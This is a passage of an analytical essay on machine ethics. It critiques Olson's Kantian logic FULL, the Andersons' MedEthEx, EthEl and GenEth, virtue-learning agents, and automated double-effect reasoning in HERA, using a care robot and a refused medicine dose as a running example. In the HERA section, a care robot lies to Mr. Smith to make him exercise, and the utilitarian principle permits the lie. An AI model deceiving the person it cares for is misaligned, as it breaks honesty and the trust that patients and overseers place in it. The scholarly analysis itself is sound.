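- Wills(*a*, φ): agent *a* wills that φ be true.
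- For(φ, ψ): the maxim of doing φ in order to achieve ψ.

Including the purpose allows FULL to distinguish a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life from someone who cuts a rival to get a job. Six rules connect these expressions:

1. If an action causes a result and the agent does it, the result is true.
2. Nobody wills both φ and not-φ.
3. If φ implies ψ, anyone who wills φ also wills ψ.
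4. Willing anything has preconditions. The one Olson specifies is being alive.
5. Acting on For(φ, ψ) entails doing φ and willing ψ.
6. Acting on For(φ, ψ) entails that φ causes ψ.

The sixth rule expresses Korsgaard's point about willing: a rational agent who adopts a means must take it to be effective.

Olson's running example is Karli, who plans to make her friend Jan a false promise of repayment to get money to travel:

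M = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The next step turns this maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything named in the purpose, becomes "all". Names that appear only in the action become "some". Here Karli becomes everyone and Jan becomes somebody, since it would be odd to imagine the whole world defrauding Jan. The result is:

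UL(M) = ∀*x* [Wills(*x*, HasTravelMoney(*x*)) → ∃*y* Does(*x*, falsePromise(*y*))]

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody.

The test starts with a consistent set of background facts and adds that Karli wills both UL(M) and M. The maxim M is impermissible if a contradiction follows and permissible if none does. A default rule makes a maxim impermissible unless someone can prove it permissible. An action for a certain purpose is obligatory if the opposite behaviour for the same purpose is impermissible.

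### The proof against the false promise

Olson's proof uses three background premises:

- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** Promising to repay causes a person to have travel money only if the other party believes the promise.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then goes as follows.

1. Karli wills UL(M). By B1, someone else wants travel money, so under that law somebody makes a false promise. By rule 3, Karli wills that somebody makes a false promise.
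2. By B3, if anybody makes a false promise, nobody believes promises. By rule 3 again, Karli wills that nobody believes them.
3. By B2, a promise that nobody believes doesn't bring in money. So Karli wills that promising is not a cause of having travel money, for her or anyone else.
4. A false promise is a kind of promise. So she wills ¬Causes(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).
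5. By rule 2, she does not will the opposite, that her false promise causes her to have the money.
6. But she also wills M. By rules 6 and 3, she therefore does will that her false promise causes her to have the money.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. Nowhere among the premises is there a statement that lying is wrong.

### Murder and never helping

The proof against murder has the same form. Karli considers murdering Jan, the other candidate for a job, to be hired over her and hold the job securely. Olson assumes that murder achieves this only if nobody murders the murderer, and that somebody wants to be hired over Karli. If everyone murders their rivals, somebody murders Karli, and her plan fails. Her aim of holding the job securely is important to the proof, because if she wanted only revenge, she could still succeed in a world where everyone murders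 their rivals, provided she killed Jan first.

In the third case, Karli resolves never to help anybody so that she has time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wills leisure and that no rational agent can live without someone else's help. Under the universal law, nobody helps anyone, so Karli wills a world in which nobody helps her and she is not alive. By rule 4, she must be alive to will anything, and she ends up willing both to be alive and not to be alive.

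The contradictions are of two kinds. In the cases of false promising and murder, Karli wills that her action both does and does not cause her purpose. Olson classifies this as a contradiction in conception, which yields a *perfect* duty never to do that action for that purpose. In the case of helping others, the contradiction concerns being alive, which is a precondition of willing anything. This is a contradiction in the will, and it yields an *imperfect* duty to help sometimes and to some extent. A robot could use this distinction to treat some duties as fixed limits and others as goals to pursue when it has time.

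### Problems with the rules and premises

B3 is false in the real world, where plenty of people break promises to repay and lenders still lend. In Korsgaard's own, weaker version, people believe promises only if promises are *normally* true. Olson concedes that promising survives occasional violations and that FULL would need extra quantifiers for "few" and "most".

More seriously, B3 makes the universal law redundant. By rule 5, Karli's own maxim entails that she makes a false promise. By B3, nobody believes promises if anyone makes a false one, so by B2 her promise gets her no money. The contradiction follows even without UL(M) and B1. With B3, honest borrowers would also fail the test. If the background facts include one false promise by a stranger, then no promise causes anyone to have travel money, and rule 6 makes even an honest promise contradictory.

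Replacing "nobody" with "few" would make the universal law affect the verdict, but the verdict would then depend on how many people the maxim covers. Suppose one borrower in fifty wants money for travel and everyone else is honest. If all the travellers lie, 98% of promises are still good, and lenders may well keep lending (unless they ask what the money is for). "A false promise to get travel money" would then pass the test, even though "a false promise to get money" would fail it.

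Rule 3 is also too strong. It implies that a surgeon who wills an operation and knows it will leave a scar also wills the scar, which erases the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. In standard modal logics, such a rule applies only to implications that are theorems of logic. Olson's proofs also apply it to implications that hold because of the background facts, as they must to use B2 and B3. But an ordinary "if φ then ψ" is true whenever ψ is true, so the rule implies that anyone who wills anything wills every background fact.

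That leads to absurd results. If the background facts include that Karli has no travel money, then she wills to have none. Her maxim also commits her to willing that she has some, which is a contradiction under rule 2. By the same reasoning, earning the money by washing dishes is also forbidden, as is acting on any other maxim whose purpose the agent hasn't yet achieved. A usable version would probably need dates on its facts and a third rule limited to causal laws.

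The duty to help also has an odd form. An obligation keeps the purpose and reverses the action, so the theorem is that Karli must help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. Olson argues at the outset that moral machines should distinguish people who cut pollution out of duty from those who do it for public relations, so a duty to help for the sake of one's own free time is an awkward result. It may also be inconsistent, since helping usually takes up leisure time. If the background facts include that helping does not cause leisure, then by rule 6 the maxim of helping for leisure is impermissible too. Its opposite, never helping, then becomes obligatory, although Olson has just proved it impermissible.

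A separate problem is that no program can confirm in every case that a maxim is permissible. A maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows, but FULL contains first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a contradiction follows from first-order premises. A program that searches long enough will find a contradiction if there is one, and anyone can then check the proof that the maxim is prohibited. If there isn't one, the program may search forever.

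The default rule doesn't help, because a program can't always tell that something is unprovable either. An engineer would have to set a time limit. Suppose the program runs out of time when testing both doing an action and omitting it for the same purpose, and the engineer treats every timeout as a prohibition. Both options are then impermissible, which by Olson's definition makes both obligatory. Reasoning about a fixed list of people and objects would avoid this, since a program can in principle check a finite case completely. Such a list may be realistic in a care home, but less so on a public road.

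### Who describes the maxim

Each of these systems starts from a maxim that somebody has already written. A single action fits many descriptions, and the verdict depends on which one the writer chooses. In Olson's example, the action in "Karli murders Jan" also fits the description "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which may pass the test. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, so the logic may reduce the need for human moral intuition without removing it.

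A related worry is tailoring, which means writing a maxim so narrowly that it passes the test. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Hardly anyone could act on this maxim, so lying would still work. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly to prevent tailoring, and FULL replaces names with variables, so the name John Doe would not help the maxim pass. An unusual purpose still might, as the travel money example shows.

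Leaving circumstances out of a maxim is a problem because many decent actions are sensible only in certain situations, but including circumstances requires deciding which ones matter. Singh discusses an example in which critics of Kant object that a man who marries another man to share a life with him acts on a maxim that fails the test, because sexual reproduction would end if every man did the same. Kantians reply that his real maxim is about marrying someone you love, which passes. Singh observes that identifying the right maxim takes social knowledge, in this case that people generally marry for love. She calls the translation from real situations to maxims an open problem and suggests that a program might learn it from examples. Those examples would already have to embody good moral judgement.

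Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports an "overwhelming consensus" among philosophers that the universal law formula fails as a decision procedure. The formula might still have a narrower use, in which people write the maxims and a program checks them.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose something close to this. They write an agent's plan as reasons that justify an action, and ask whether the agent can rationally believe that everyone with those reasons could act the same way while the reasons still held. They derive the question by logic and answer it by observation. For example, a thief's reasons are that he wants a watch on open display and can get away with taking it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install security, and he could no longer get away with it. A designer could check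 this by asking shop owners how they would respond. Similarly, an ambulance may not use its siren on every trip merely to arrive sooner, if drivers would come to ignore sirens. This test handles B3 better than FULL does, because nobody has to write a false generalisation into the program, but someone must still state the reasons honestly.

### Whether Kant would allow a Kantian machine

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that Kantian ethics forbids building Kantian machines. White sets out the argument and replies to it in *Autonomous Reboot*. A Kantian agent is rational and free, and others must treat it as an end in itself. But engineers build robots to serve human purposes, so they would be creating such an agent merely as a means. Tonkens also thought it hypocritical to ask machines to follow rules that don't permit their creation. A machine that followed the rules consistently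 would have to regard its own existence as morally abhorrent.

A Kantian agent must also be free to act wrongly, or the moral law would not apply to it as something it *ought* to obey. But engineers want a robot that reliably behaves well. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* concludes that we can't morally want robots to be genuine moral agents, only to simulate moral behaviour.

White replies that the people who build such a machine need not use it *merely* as a means. If they build it in good conscience and leave it free to pursue moral ends, they treat it as an end too. He also cites Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that the kind of body a moral agent has is irrelevant, and that if we can create more moral agents and don't, we neglect one of our natural gifts. The argument from natural gifts seems weak, because the duty to develop one's talents lets people choose which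 talents to develop and so can't require anyone to build robots. White's first reply is better, but it applies only to a machine that its owners would release from service, and few customers would buy a machine on those terms.

Benossi and Bernecker argue in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* that robots can't meet Kant's standards for moral agency, and that it is permissible to prevent them from becoming moral persons. If so, Tonkens's objection doesn't apply to programs like FULL. A care robot that runs FULL applies a test to sentences. In Moor's terms it is an explicit ethical agent rather than a full ethical agent, and giving it work does not wrong it.

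That answer creates a problem, because a robot without a will has no purposes in Kant's sense. The second half of For(φ, ψ) is then only a label that the programmer attaches, although judging purposes was supposed to be FULL's main advantage. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) suggests concentrating on what Kant called duties of right, which concern whether an action can coexist with everyone else's freedom. These duties suit robots better than duties of virtue because fulfilling them requires no particular motive.

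### A maxim for the refused dose

In the refused-dose example, the robot can notify the nurse or keep the resident's confidence and remind him later. If the background facts include that the robot isn't alive, rule 4 produces a contradiction whatever the robot wills, so FULL can't assess the robot's maxim. We can avoid this by imagining a human carer in the robot's place.

The maxim "report his refusal in order to protect his health" becomes the universal law that everyone who wills a resident's health reports that resident's refusals. Whether this law defeats the maxim's purpose depends on how residents would react. If they all began hiding refusals, carers would have nothing to report and the maxim would fail the test, but it would pass if a carer always watched them swallow.

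In between, reporting can be more or less effective, but FULL does not represent degrees of effectiveness. Reporting cuts the chance of a missed dose from 40% to 10%, but only if the carer knows about the refusal. Suppose that under universal reporting a fraction *h* of refusers hide their refusal, and all of them miss the dose. The overall chance of a missed dose is then 10% + 90% × *h*, which exceeds 40% when more than a third of refusers hide their refusal. Applying the test therefore requires a forecast of residents' behaviour, the kind of question Kim and colleagues would leave to observation.

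Silence may pass the test as well. If every carer acted on the maxim "keep his refusal private so that he goes on confiding in me", this would not destroy trust. If both maxims pass, the test leaves the choice open, but it more clearly rules out deception. Suppose a carer promises secrecy so that the man will go on confiding, then reports him anyway. The plan works only while residents believe such promises, and they would stop believing them if every carer did this. So the robot should not promise the man secrecy while it keeps the option of calling the nurse.

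Under Lindner and Bentzen's program, reporting is permissible as far as the resident is concerned, because the goal benefits him and none of the goals harms him. Their definition of an end ignores what he wants or has agreed to, so it would also permit a surgeon to amputate an unwilling patient's leg to save his life. Strangely, the program restricts reporting because of the nurse instead. Her visit affects her and helps to bring about the goal, so the robot uses her as a means and may not call her unless her own good is also among its goals.

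Kim and colleagues come closer to the resident's complaint with a separate principle of autonomy, which forbids adopting a plan that you must regard as incompatible with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. The resident plans to decline the dose and keep that private, and calling the nurse is incompatible with his plan. If he agreed when he moved in that staff would be told about missed medicine, he has consented to the call. Without such an agreement, the robot would need to show that his plan is unethical, but an adult who turns down a pill has usually done nothing wrong.

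## Learning the weight of duties from ethicists' verdicts

Ross listed several prima facie duties but left people to settle conflicts between them by intuition. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, thought this made rationalising too easy, because a person can do whatever she likes and then call the duty that supports it the weightiest. They proposed collecting cases on which ethicists agree and having a program search for a rule that gives the same answers.

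Anderson, Anderson and Armen started with a utilitarian program called Jeremy. Its user rated how much pleasure each action would bring each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied each rating by its likelihood and added up the results for each action. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they replaced this method because utilitarianism can justify killing one person to save five. They kept the small whole numbers but scored each duty separately.

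### Four patients who refuse treatment

Their program MedEthEx advises on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either try again to change his mind or accept his decision as final. The relevant duties are non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, taken from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's standard textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which also includes justice. A refusal counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands his situation, is free from outside pressure and is not acting from something like pain or an irrational fear.

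Both options get a score from −2 to +2 for each duty. Under non-maleficence, for instance, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, taking the verdicts from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The scores below are in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

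| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Drug for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, by a patient in denial | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Surgery to remove a facial growth, out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

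The program works with the differences between the two options. For the chemotherapy patient, trying again minus accepting gives (2, 2, −2), which is a positive example of one action being preferable to another. Swapping the options gives (−2, −2, 2), a negative example.

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The Andersons' version starts with a rule so loose that it covers everything, then raises the minimum differences until the negative examples drop out. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds an alternative condition to cover it. Writing ΔN, ΔB and ΔA for the differences in non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these holds:

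1. ΔA ≥ 3
2. ΔN ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
3. ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
4. ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

The chemotherapy case meets condition 3, because ΔN is 2 and ΔA is −2. The swapped version meets none of the conditions, so the program advises trying again. In ordinary language, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or forgo a large benefit.

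The program always advises accepting a fully autonomous refusal, which settles nine of the 18 cases. In those cases, the only moral judgment is made before the program runs, when somebody decides that the refusal is fully autonomous. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic without being able to foresee the consequences. The medicine and the danger are the same as in the religious case, but the program advises trying again to persuade the patient.

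### What four verdicts can establish

The Andersons used conditions instead of weights because they had proved that fixed weights can't capture how these duties interact. No set of positive weights fits the training cases. If *n*, *b* and *a* are the weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, accepting the religious refusal requires 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*, while challenging the chemotherapy refusal requires *a* < *n* + *b*.

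However, this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +5 instead of +2, the weights *n* = 1, *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.5 give the right verdict in all four training cases. They also agree with the learned rule in 13 of the other 14. The exception is a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, where the treatment would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit. In that case, the weights favour accepting the refusal, while the learned rule favours trying again.

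That one case matters because Anderson and colleagues say their rule supports Ross's view that avoiding harm counts for more than doing good. Under the rule, some harm is enough to justify challenging a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, but some benefit is not. None of the training cases involved some harm alone, since the chemotherapy patient stood both to suffer harm and to lose a benefit. Weights that treat harm and benefit equally fit the same four verdicts, so those verdicts don't support Ross's view. An ethicist might well agree with the learned rule on the disputed case, but any support for Ross would then come from that new verdict.

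The rule can also contradict itself outside its original dilemma. In all 18 cases, harm and benefit favour the same option. Suppose instead that one treatment prevents severe harm and another greatly improves the patient's life, with no difference in autonomy. The first is preferable by condition 3 and the second by condition 4, so each is better than the other. Anderson and colleagues planned to try the rule on other dilemmas involving the same duties, and this example suggests they would have had to retrain it.

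MedEthEx remained a proof of concept, and according to Nallur nobody tested it with users on site. A later advisory system, METHAD, starts from the same textbook principles but replaces the logical conditions with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which learned causal links connect facts about a case to a recommendation.

### From adviser to robot

The Andersons next put a learned rule into Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran. Nao could find a patient, bring her medicine, talk to her and e-mail an overseer. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) believe Nao was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. The overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and the hours that harm takes to develop, and the greatest benefit of taking it and the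 hours before that benefit is lost.

The robot uses these figures to calculate how the score for each duty changes over time. If a missed dose leads to severe harm (a score of 2) after four hours, and the harm grows steadily, the score reaches 1 after two hours. The robot reminds the patient once reminding becomes preferable to waiting, and contacts the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit. A patient can therefore put off a vitamin pill for much longer than a heart drug.

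According to *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' own account in Scientific American, the robot's rule is to challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. The rule no longer requires that the refusal be less than fully autonomous. MedEthEx would respect the decision of the man with religious objections to antibiotics, but the robot would give him reminders and then e-mail his doctor. None of the overseer's five figures concerns the patient's reasons, so the robot probably had no way to apply the missing condition. But without it, the robot challenges these refusals whether or not there is any doubt about the patient's autonomy.

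The Andersons call a fuller version of this robot EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare". They imagine a resident who is busy talking and tells EthEl he'll take his medicine later. EthEl accepts this because only his comfort is at stake. By the time EthEl reminds him again, a doctor has warned that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain. He ignores the reminder, and EthEl explains to him why it can't accept another delay, then tells a nurse.

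### A general tool and its test

MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that builds the list with an ethicist as she enters cases. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports the contradiction. She must then add a feature that distinguishes them or widen the scale for a feature they share.

The example is a car that can take control from its driver. The car has five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. When the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, taking control scores (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) on these duties and leaving him alone scores (0, 0, 1, −1, 1). The ethicist's verdict is to leave him alone. If he is speeding for no good reason, the car should take over. Six such cases produced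 a rule with five alternative conditions.

One condition makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in lane, whatever else it does. Another makes an action preferable if it does better at preventing harm to people. Suppose the car can either stay in its lane and endanger a pedestrian or swerve out of it and protect her. Each action is then preferable to the other. The Andersons let a system choose freely between equally preferable actions, so presumably the car could do either. They acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything. Adding the pedestrian case as a seventh would correct this particular fault, but someone would have to think of the case first.

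To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases (about 88%). On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program.

Several details make this result less impressive. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the questions were cases from the program's training, so agreement on those could show only that other ethicists shared the original verdicts. And since each dilemma has two possible actions, choosing at random would produce agreement about half the time. The Andersons suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would increase agreement, but it would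 not change the rule.

The ethicists disagreed most about patients refusing treatment, which was MedEthEx's subject. Anderson and Anderson reply that a robot is unlikely to handle such a sensitive matter alone. This reply is reasonable, although they had chosen medicine partly because they expected more agreement there than in other areas of applied ethics.

In the programme's later work, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) gave an eldercare robot more actions to choose from, and ran their method in both a simulated and a real robot. One version had six actions: charging, reminding, engaging a resident, warning, notifying and looking for a task. The robot scored each action on seven duties, including keeping its commitments and staying ready for work. When a dose is due, reminding scores +1 for keeping commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot gives the reminder. People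 still supply the duties and scores, but the robot's sensors now determine which scores apply.

### Whose judgement to learn from

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to relying on intuitions at all. Morally irrelevant details can sway intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect. They admit in a footnote that the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave as they say people should, not whether ethicists judge cases soundly.

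Hooker and Kim also criticise the scoring of autonomy. Suppose a company gives false evidence against a manager to raise its share price, and 10,000 shareholders gain. They say the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the shareholders' gains. But the learned rule doesn't add scores together, and a large enough difference in autonomy meets condition 1 regardless of the benefits on the other side. The real weakness is the five-point scale, which leaves little room to distinguish a benefit to one person from the same benefit to thousands.

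The Andersons hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues respond that declining to act is also a moral choice, and that it loses whatever good the machine could have done. Handing the decision to a person often avoids this problem, but not in the refused-dose example, because the resident objects to involving the nurse.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a machine may need only one duty, which is to bring about a satisfactory level of expected welfare. Such a machine can reach the same verdict as the Andersons' robot in their healthcare case, so agreement with ethicists in that case doesn't show that there are several basic duties, as Ross held.

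Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, would have the robot learn from its user instead of from ethicists. She doubts that anyone is an expert on how others should live, and points out that the Andersons' rule can't adapt to an individual resident. She also thinks three duties are too few, because they merge physical health with mental well-being and omit dignity and privacy. In her design, which nobody had built when she wrote, the robot presents scenarios to learn how the user ranks values such as health and privacy, and keeps adjusting as the user comments on its decisions. More simply, Robohub asked its readers what a home-care robot should do when an elderly woman called Annie refuses her medicine.

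Misselhorn's proposal works better for a private choice like this one, because the person who bears the risk also sets the priorities. It helps less when a robot must divide its time between two residents with different rankings. She worries about people who have come to expect too little, such as an old man who feels he doesn't deserve care, and suggests discussing such preferences with users instead of just recording them. Alternatively, patients and professionals could draw up the rules together.

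### Learning from admired people

Virtue ethics offers another kind of teacher, someone whose character is worth imitating. Zhong and colleagues list seven works on virtue-based machines. One is by Govindarajulu and colleagues, who in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2019) formalised part of the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory that people recognise good character by admiring it. Their definitions run roughly as follows:

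- A learner *admires* someone for an action if it believes that she did it and that its effects were good on balance.
- An *exemplar* is someone the learner has admired at least a set number of times.
- A *trait* is a disposition to do a certain kind of action in a certain kind of situation.
- A *virtue* is a trait that enough exemplars share.

The learner finds traits by generalising. If it sees an admired nurse tell the truth to one resident and then to another, it can infer the disposition to tell the truth to any resident.

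The weak point is how the learner chooses whom to admire. If admiration depends on good effects, the learner is already choosing exemplars by their consequences, and a nurse who keeps confidences even when this does some harm to her patients' health may never qualify. The definitions also leave out motive and practical wisdom. A nurse who tells the truth because she respects her patients would give the learner the same data as one who is afraid of getting caught lying. Practical wisdom is Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a situation calls for, and a robot that has learned both honesty and kindness would still need it to answer a frightened resident who asks how ill he is. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe their formalisation as embryonic, which seems fair.

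Jakob Stenseke has built artificial virtuous agents that learn from experience in a simulated tragedy of the commons, where each agent gains by taking more than its share but all lose if everyone does so. Each agent has adjustable dispositions, such as generosity, and changes them according to how well its actions serve a goal that stands for flourishing. The agents learn to cooperate. But the designer defines flourishing, so a different definition could produce a different character. And unlike a generous person, who shares because someone else is hungry, an agent shares because sharing has served its goal. Vishwanath and colleagues have proposed training artificial virtuous agents in role-playing games full of moral dilemmas.

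Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes robots for people with mild cognitive impairment. The designers want these robots to consider the agent's character as well as the action and its consequences. MedEthEx would be hard to apply to these patients because it assumes that the person refusing treatment is competent.

### Scoring the refused dose

When MedEthEx's rule is applied to the refused dose, notifying the nurse counts as challenging the resident's decision, and reminding him later counts as accepting it. Beneficence stays at 0. The differences below are the score for notifying minus the score for reminding.

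| How someone scores the case | ΔN, ΔB, ΔA | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, fully autonomous refusal | 4, 0, −3 | Remind later |
| Severe harm, refusal not fully autonomous | 4, 0, −2 | Notify |
| The same, but harm scores 0 because it is unlikely | 0, 0, −2 | Remind later |
| Severe harm, not fully autonomous, notifying scores −2 for autonomy | 4, 0, −3 | Remind later |
| Severe harm, notifying doesn't affect autonomy | 4, 0, 0 | Notify |

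The harm would be severe, at 8 out of 10, but its chance is only 10% even if the robot just reminds him. MedEthEx's scale refers to what an action will *probably* cause, so taken literally, it gives this harm a score of 0. The Andersons let probability affect a duty's score instead of making it a separate feature, so whoever enters the scores has to decide how a small chance of serious harm compares with a near-certain minor one.

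The last two rows reflect a dispute about what autonomy is. When Hooker and Kim code a similar case in the Andersons' style, they give notifying a supervisor −2. But in their own view, notifying her doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't stop him from doing anything he had planned to do. He may prefer that she not know, but they don't count a preference as a plan. This view seems too narrow, since reading someone's diary doesn't interfere with her plans either, and she would still have good reason to object.

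The resident's request for secrecy has no weight of its own in any row. Ross's duty of fidelity would cover a promise to keep his secret, but fidelity isn't listed separately among the textbook principles behind MedEthEx, and privacy isn't one of MedEthEx's three duties. Adding either duty would mean scoring new cases and asking ethicists for new verdicts.

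## The doctrine of double effect, and a robot that consults several theories

In MedEthEx, a harm lowers an action's score by the same amount whether it is part of the plan or an unwanted by-product. The doctrine of double effect treats the two differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if she aims only to save her own life and uses no more force than she needs. Later versions allow an action with a good effect and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

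- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The agent aims at the good effect, not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is large enough to justify the bad one.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a pilot may bomb a military target although he foresees that civilians will die, but he may not bomb civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, even if the same number die. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives.

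### The doctrine in logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated the doctrine into a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do at a given time. Another part of the logic keeps track of which facts hold at each moment and how actions change them. An action complies with the doctrine if it satisfies four clauses:

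- **F1.** No rule forbids the action.
- **F2.** The total utility of its effects, up to a chosen time limit, exceeds a threshold.
- **F3.** The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- **F4.** No bad effect is a means to a good one.

To check F4, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect, then works out whether the good effect would still occur. If it would not, the bad effect was a means to the good effect.

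Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested this on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of it, which will kill him and stop the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1. If each death is counted once, both actions have a net benefit of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so they satisfy F2. They also satisfy F1 and F3. The programmers gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, and in this logic an agent that believes it has an obligation intends to fulfil it.

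Only F4 distinguishes the cases. If the program deletes the third person from the switching case, the trolley still turns away and the two people survive, so his death is a side effect. If it deletes him from the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley, so F4 forbids the push.

The two cases took 39 and 38 formulae to describe. Simulating them with and without the action took between 0.59 and 1.12 seconds per run. The program checked F1 and F3 for both cases in 0.57 seconds, and F4 took 0.49 seconds for switching and 0.055 for pushing. Such delays would be acceptable for a care robot but not for a car about to crash, and the simulated world contained only a trolley and a few people. As with the Kantian program FULL, the logic is also too expressive to guarantee an answer in every case.

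The four clauses don't require the agent to minimise harm. If it also had a brake that would stop the trolley without hurting anyone, switching would still satisfy F1 to F4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state a fifth condition, that the action is unavoidable and the agent would rather not have to perform it, but they left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. The program also can't represent probabilities.

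F4 can also be too strict. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their test is less intuitive when the good and bad effects involve the same object, and in medicine these effects usually involve the same patient. If chemotherapy cures a woman and makes her hair fall out, deleting her from the scenario also deletes the cure. Taken literally, the test would count her hair loss as a means to the cure and forbid the treatment.

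### One model, several principles

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that evaluates the same situation by several principles. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel give the library a model that contains the available actions, their possible consequences, a utility for each, and what the agent intends by each action. Equations in the model link causes to effects, and every variable is either true or false.

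One of their examples is a care robot that wants Mr. Smith to exercise. It tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, which is a lie. The model contains this chain:

lie → false belief → motivation → exercise → health

The false belief has a utility of −1, being healthy +5 and being unhealthy −5. Lying therefore scores −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying scores −5, so the utilitarian principle requires lying.

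The principle of double effect forbids the lie, although the lie meets most of the conditions. The model treats the act itself as neutral, the robot intends Mr. Smith's health and not his false belief, and the total is positive. To test whether the false belief is a means to his health, HERA sets the variable for that belief to "false", leaves the lie in place and recalculates the rest of the chain. Mr. Smith is then no longer motivated and doesn't become healthy, so the robot uses a bad effect to produce a good one. This test handles chemotherapy better than F4 does, because HERA can remove the hair loss from the model without removing the patient.

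HERA also includes a Pareto principle, which forbids an action only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Lindner and colleagues applied all three principles to the lie, a trolley case, and a sinking boat. In the boat case, the crew can save three people by throwing overboard the heaviest person, who will drown whatever they do.

| Action | Utilitarian | Double effect | Pareto |
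|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Leave the trolley | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permitted |
| Throw the man overboard | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Let the boat sink | Forbidden | Not applicable | Forbidden |
| Lie to Mr. Smith | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Don't lie | Forbidden | Not applicable | Permitted |

Double effect doesn't apply to doing nothing, because in these models doing nothing has no direct consequences.

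Lindner and colleagues put HERA on a robot called IMMANUEL, which discusses dilemmas with people. HERA returns a verdict and the conditions that the action violates, and the robot turns these into speech and gestures from a database. It might explain that lying is wrong because it uses a bad means. In their experiments, the conversations seemed to help some people become aware of their own moral standards. People wrote the models of the dilemmas by hand, so IMMANUEL did not have to recognise a dilemma or act in one.

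### Judging whole plans

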